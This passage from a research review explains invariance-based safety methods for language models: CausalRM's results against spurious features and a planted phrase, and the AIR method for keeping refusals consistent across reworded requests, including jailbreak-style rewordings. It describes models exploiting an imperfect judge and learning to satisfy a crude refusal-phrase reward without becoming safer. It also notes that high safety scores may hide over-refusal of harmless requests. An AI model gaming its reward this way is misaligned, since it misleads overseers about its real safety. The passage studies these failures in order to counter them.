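| InfoRM | 73.7% | 60.1% | 42.7% and 24.2% |
| CausalRM | 75.2% | 60.9% | – |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, CausalRM was about three points more accurate than the standard reward model and less than one point more accurate than InfoRM. Guessing would be right half the time, so CausalRM recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in the move to new data. The language models trained with CausalRM did better than expected from those small gains, and two other judge models also rated them above those trained with the standard reward model.

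CausalRM also did well on a planted shortcut. The researchers put the words "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then added them to both kinds equally often in the test. Average accuracy on familiar kinds of data fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. On the less familiar collections, CausalRM averaged 61.2%, against 57.9% for an MMD penalty like the one used by Wang and colleagues, even though the researchers had set up that method to ignore this specific phrase.

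These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that its "causal" and "non-causal" parts are correctly named. The training objective defines the "causal" part as whatever helps predict preferences and the "non-causal" part as whatever doesn't. A spurious feature can predict the training labels as well as a causal one, as the mention of the minority group did in forums A and B, so the objective does nothing to keep it out of the "causal" part. The second predictor would even help push it out of the "non-causal" part.

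The paper proves that the causal factors are identifiable, but the proof assumes several environments that differ in their spurious features and a learned representation with the same distribution in all of them. The training method uses no environment labels and doesn't enforce matching distributions, so it is unclear why CausalRM resisted the planted phrase. Its two limits on information seem to matter, because removing both lowered accuracy on the familiar data with the phrase by 24.6 points.

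The best evidence that CausalRM tracks a cause comes from mathematics. The researchers took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, making it wrong. The reward fell in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM and in 65.0% for the standard model. This kind of experiment justifies calling one feature "causal", because everyone agrees that a correct solution needs the right answer. The paper doesn't report an equivalent test for safety, which would change only whether a response is harmful. That test would be harder to design, because people would first have to agree on which edits make a response harmful.

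### Many versions of one request

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied invariance to the language model's own behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but comply when the wording disguises it. The researchers wrote several versions of each request and treated the versions as environments. The right behaviour should be the same in all of them because the underlying request is the same.

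The versions differ in how reliably a computer can grade the answers. Some, called "anchors", are multiple-choice questions or have another strict format that a simple rule can check. The open-ended versions, including ones worded to get around refusals, need a language model as a judge, and training can exploit the judge's mistakes.

V-REx seems a natural fit, but, as with the easy and hard forums, it can equalise the errors by making the better environment worse. For one anchor and one open version, with errors Rₐ and Rₒ, the objective is

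½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

Suppose the anchor's error is 0.1, the open version's error is 0.5, and λ is 10.

| | Anchor error | Open error | Average error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The anchor gets worse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| The open version gets better | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Improving the open version would be best, but training moves in small steps, and a step that worsens the answers to multiple-choice questions also lowers the total. Wang and colleagues prove that such a step exists whenever λ is above 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ), here 2.5, unless any change that affects one error must also affect the other.

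Their solution, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), replaces the penalty with

λ(Rₒ − [Rₐ])²

where the brackets mean that training treats the anchor's error as a fixed number. The penalty then gives no direct push to make the anchor worse and acts only on the open version. The anchor's performance can still change, because the same network answers both versions.

If the open version scores lower than the anchor, AIR's penalty reinforces the open version's well-scored answers more strongly. If the open version scores higher, the penalty discourages the excess, treating it as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. This assumes that scores from the rule and the judge are comparable. If an open version really were easier than its anchor, AIR would discourage good answers to it.

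Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics together. They tested it on groups of prompts made with different models and procedures from the training groups. The table shows the share of these unseen groups in which the model got every version right. GRPO and GSPO are two reinforcement-learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt.

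| Training method | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |
| GSPO | 16.7% | 19.1% | 54.9% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 12.8% | 11.8% | 45.1% |
| GSPO with AIR | 63.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

AIR improves safety and moral reasoning substantially with both methods. Getting every version right is a demanding standard, but AIR also raised accuracy on individual safety prompts, from 73.0% to 88.2% with GRPO. It is less certain that V-REx hurts performance on unseen safety groups. The percentages are consistent with a test of 102 groups, of which GRPO alone got 14 right and GRPO with V-REx got 9, and that difference could be due to chance. The harm was much clearer on familiar safety groups, where V-REx lowered the score from 71.2% to 35.4%.

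Mathematics is a useful comparison because a rule can check most of the answers, which leaves less of a gap in reliability for V-REx to exploit. With GRPO, V-REx did slightly better than the baseline on mathematics. AIR raised the score by 20 points with GRPO but lowered it by nearly 4 with GSPO.

Wang and colleagues also tested optimisation against a poor reward. They replaced the judge for open versions with a crude rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The model trained with GRPO soon scored almost perfectly on this rule, but its answers were not correspondingly safe when a stricter judge graded them. The model trained with AIR also learned to satisfy the rule, but it did much better with the stricter judge. Reliable grading of some versions can therefore partly make up for very poor grading of others.

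Wang and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of different versions of a request were about 17% closer together after training with AIR than with GRPO alone. They take this to confirm that the model had learned to recognise the underlying intent. This is weak evidence, because the distances would also shrink if all the representations became smaller.

All the AIR results come from one base model. A frozen copy of that model scored the open answers on safety and moral reasoning during training, and GPT-4.1 scored the open answers in the final tests, so some of the gain could reflect the kinds of refusal that language models tend to score highly. The safety prompts came from a collection of harmful requests, so a high score on them doesn't show that the model still answers harmless ones. Setting the penalty strength λ too high also lowered accuracy.

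AIR also relies on people to decide which prompts belong together, so the model doesn't have to discover the invariance itself, as with the rewritten cases in UniGuard. This may be why AIR succeeded with far fewer assumptions about causes. But the model learns to ignore only the kinds of difference that the designers varied, and it can't detect a wrong grouping. If a developer grouped a question from a medical site with the same question from a children's site, AIR would train the model to treat them alike, even if the sites had different policies.
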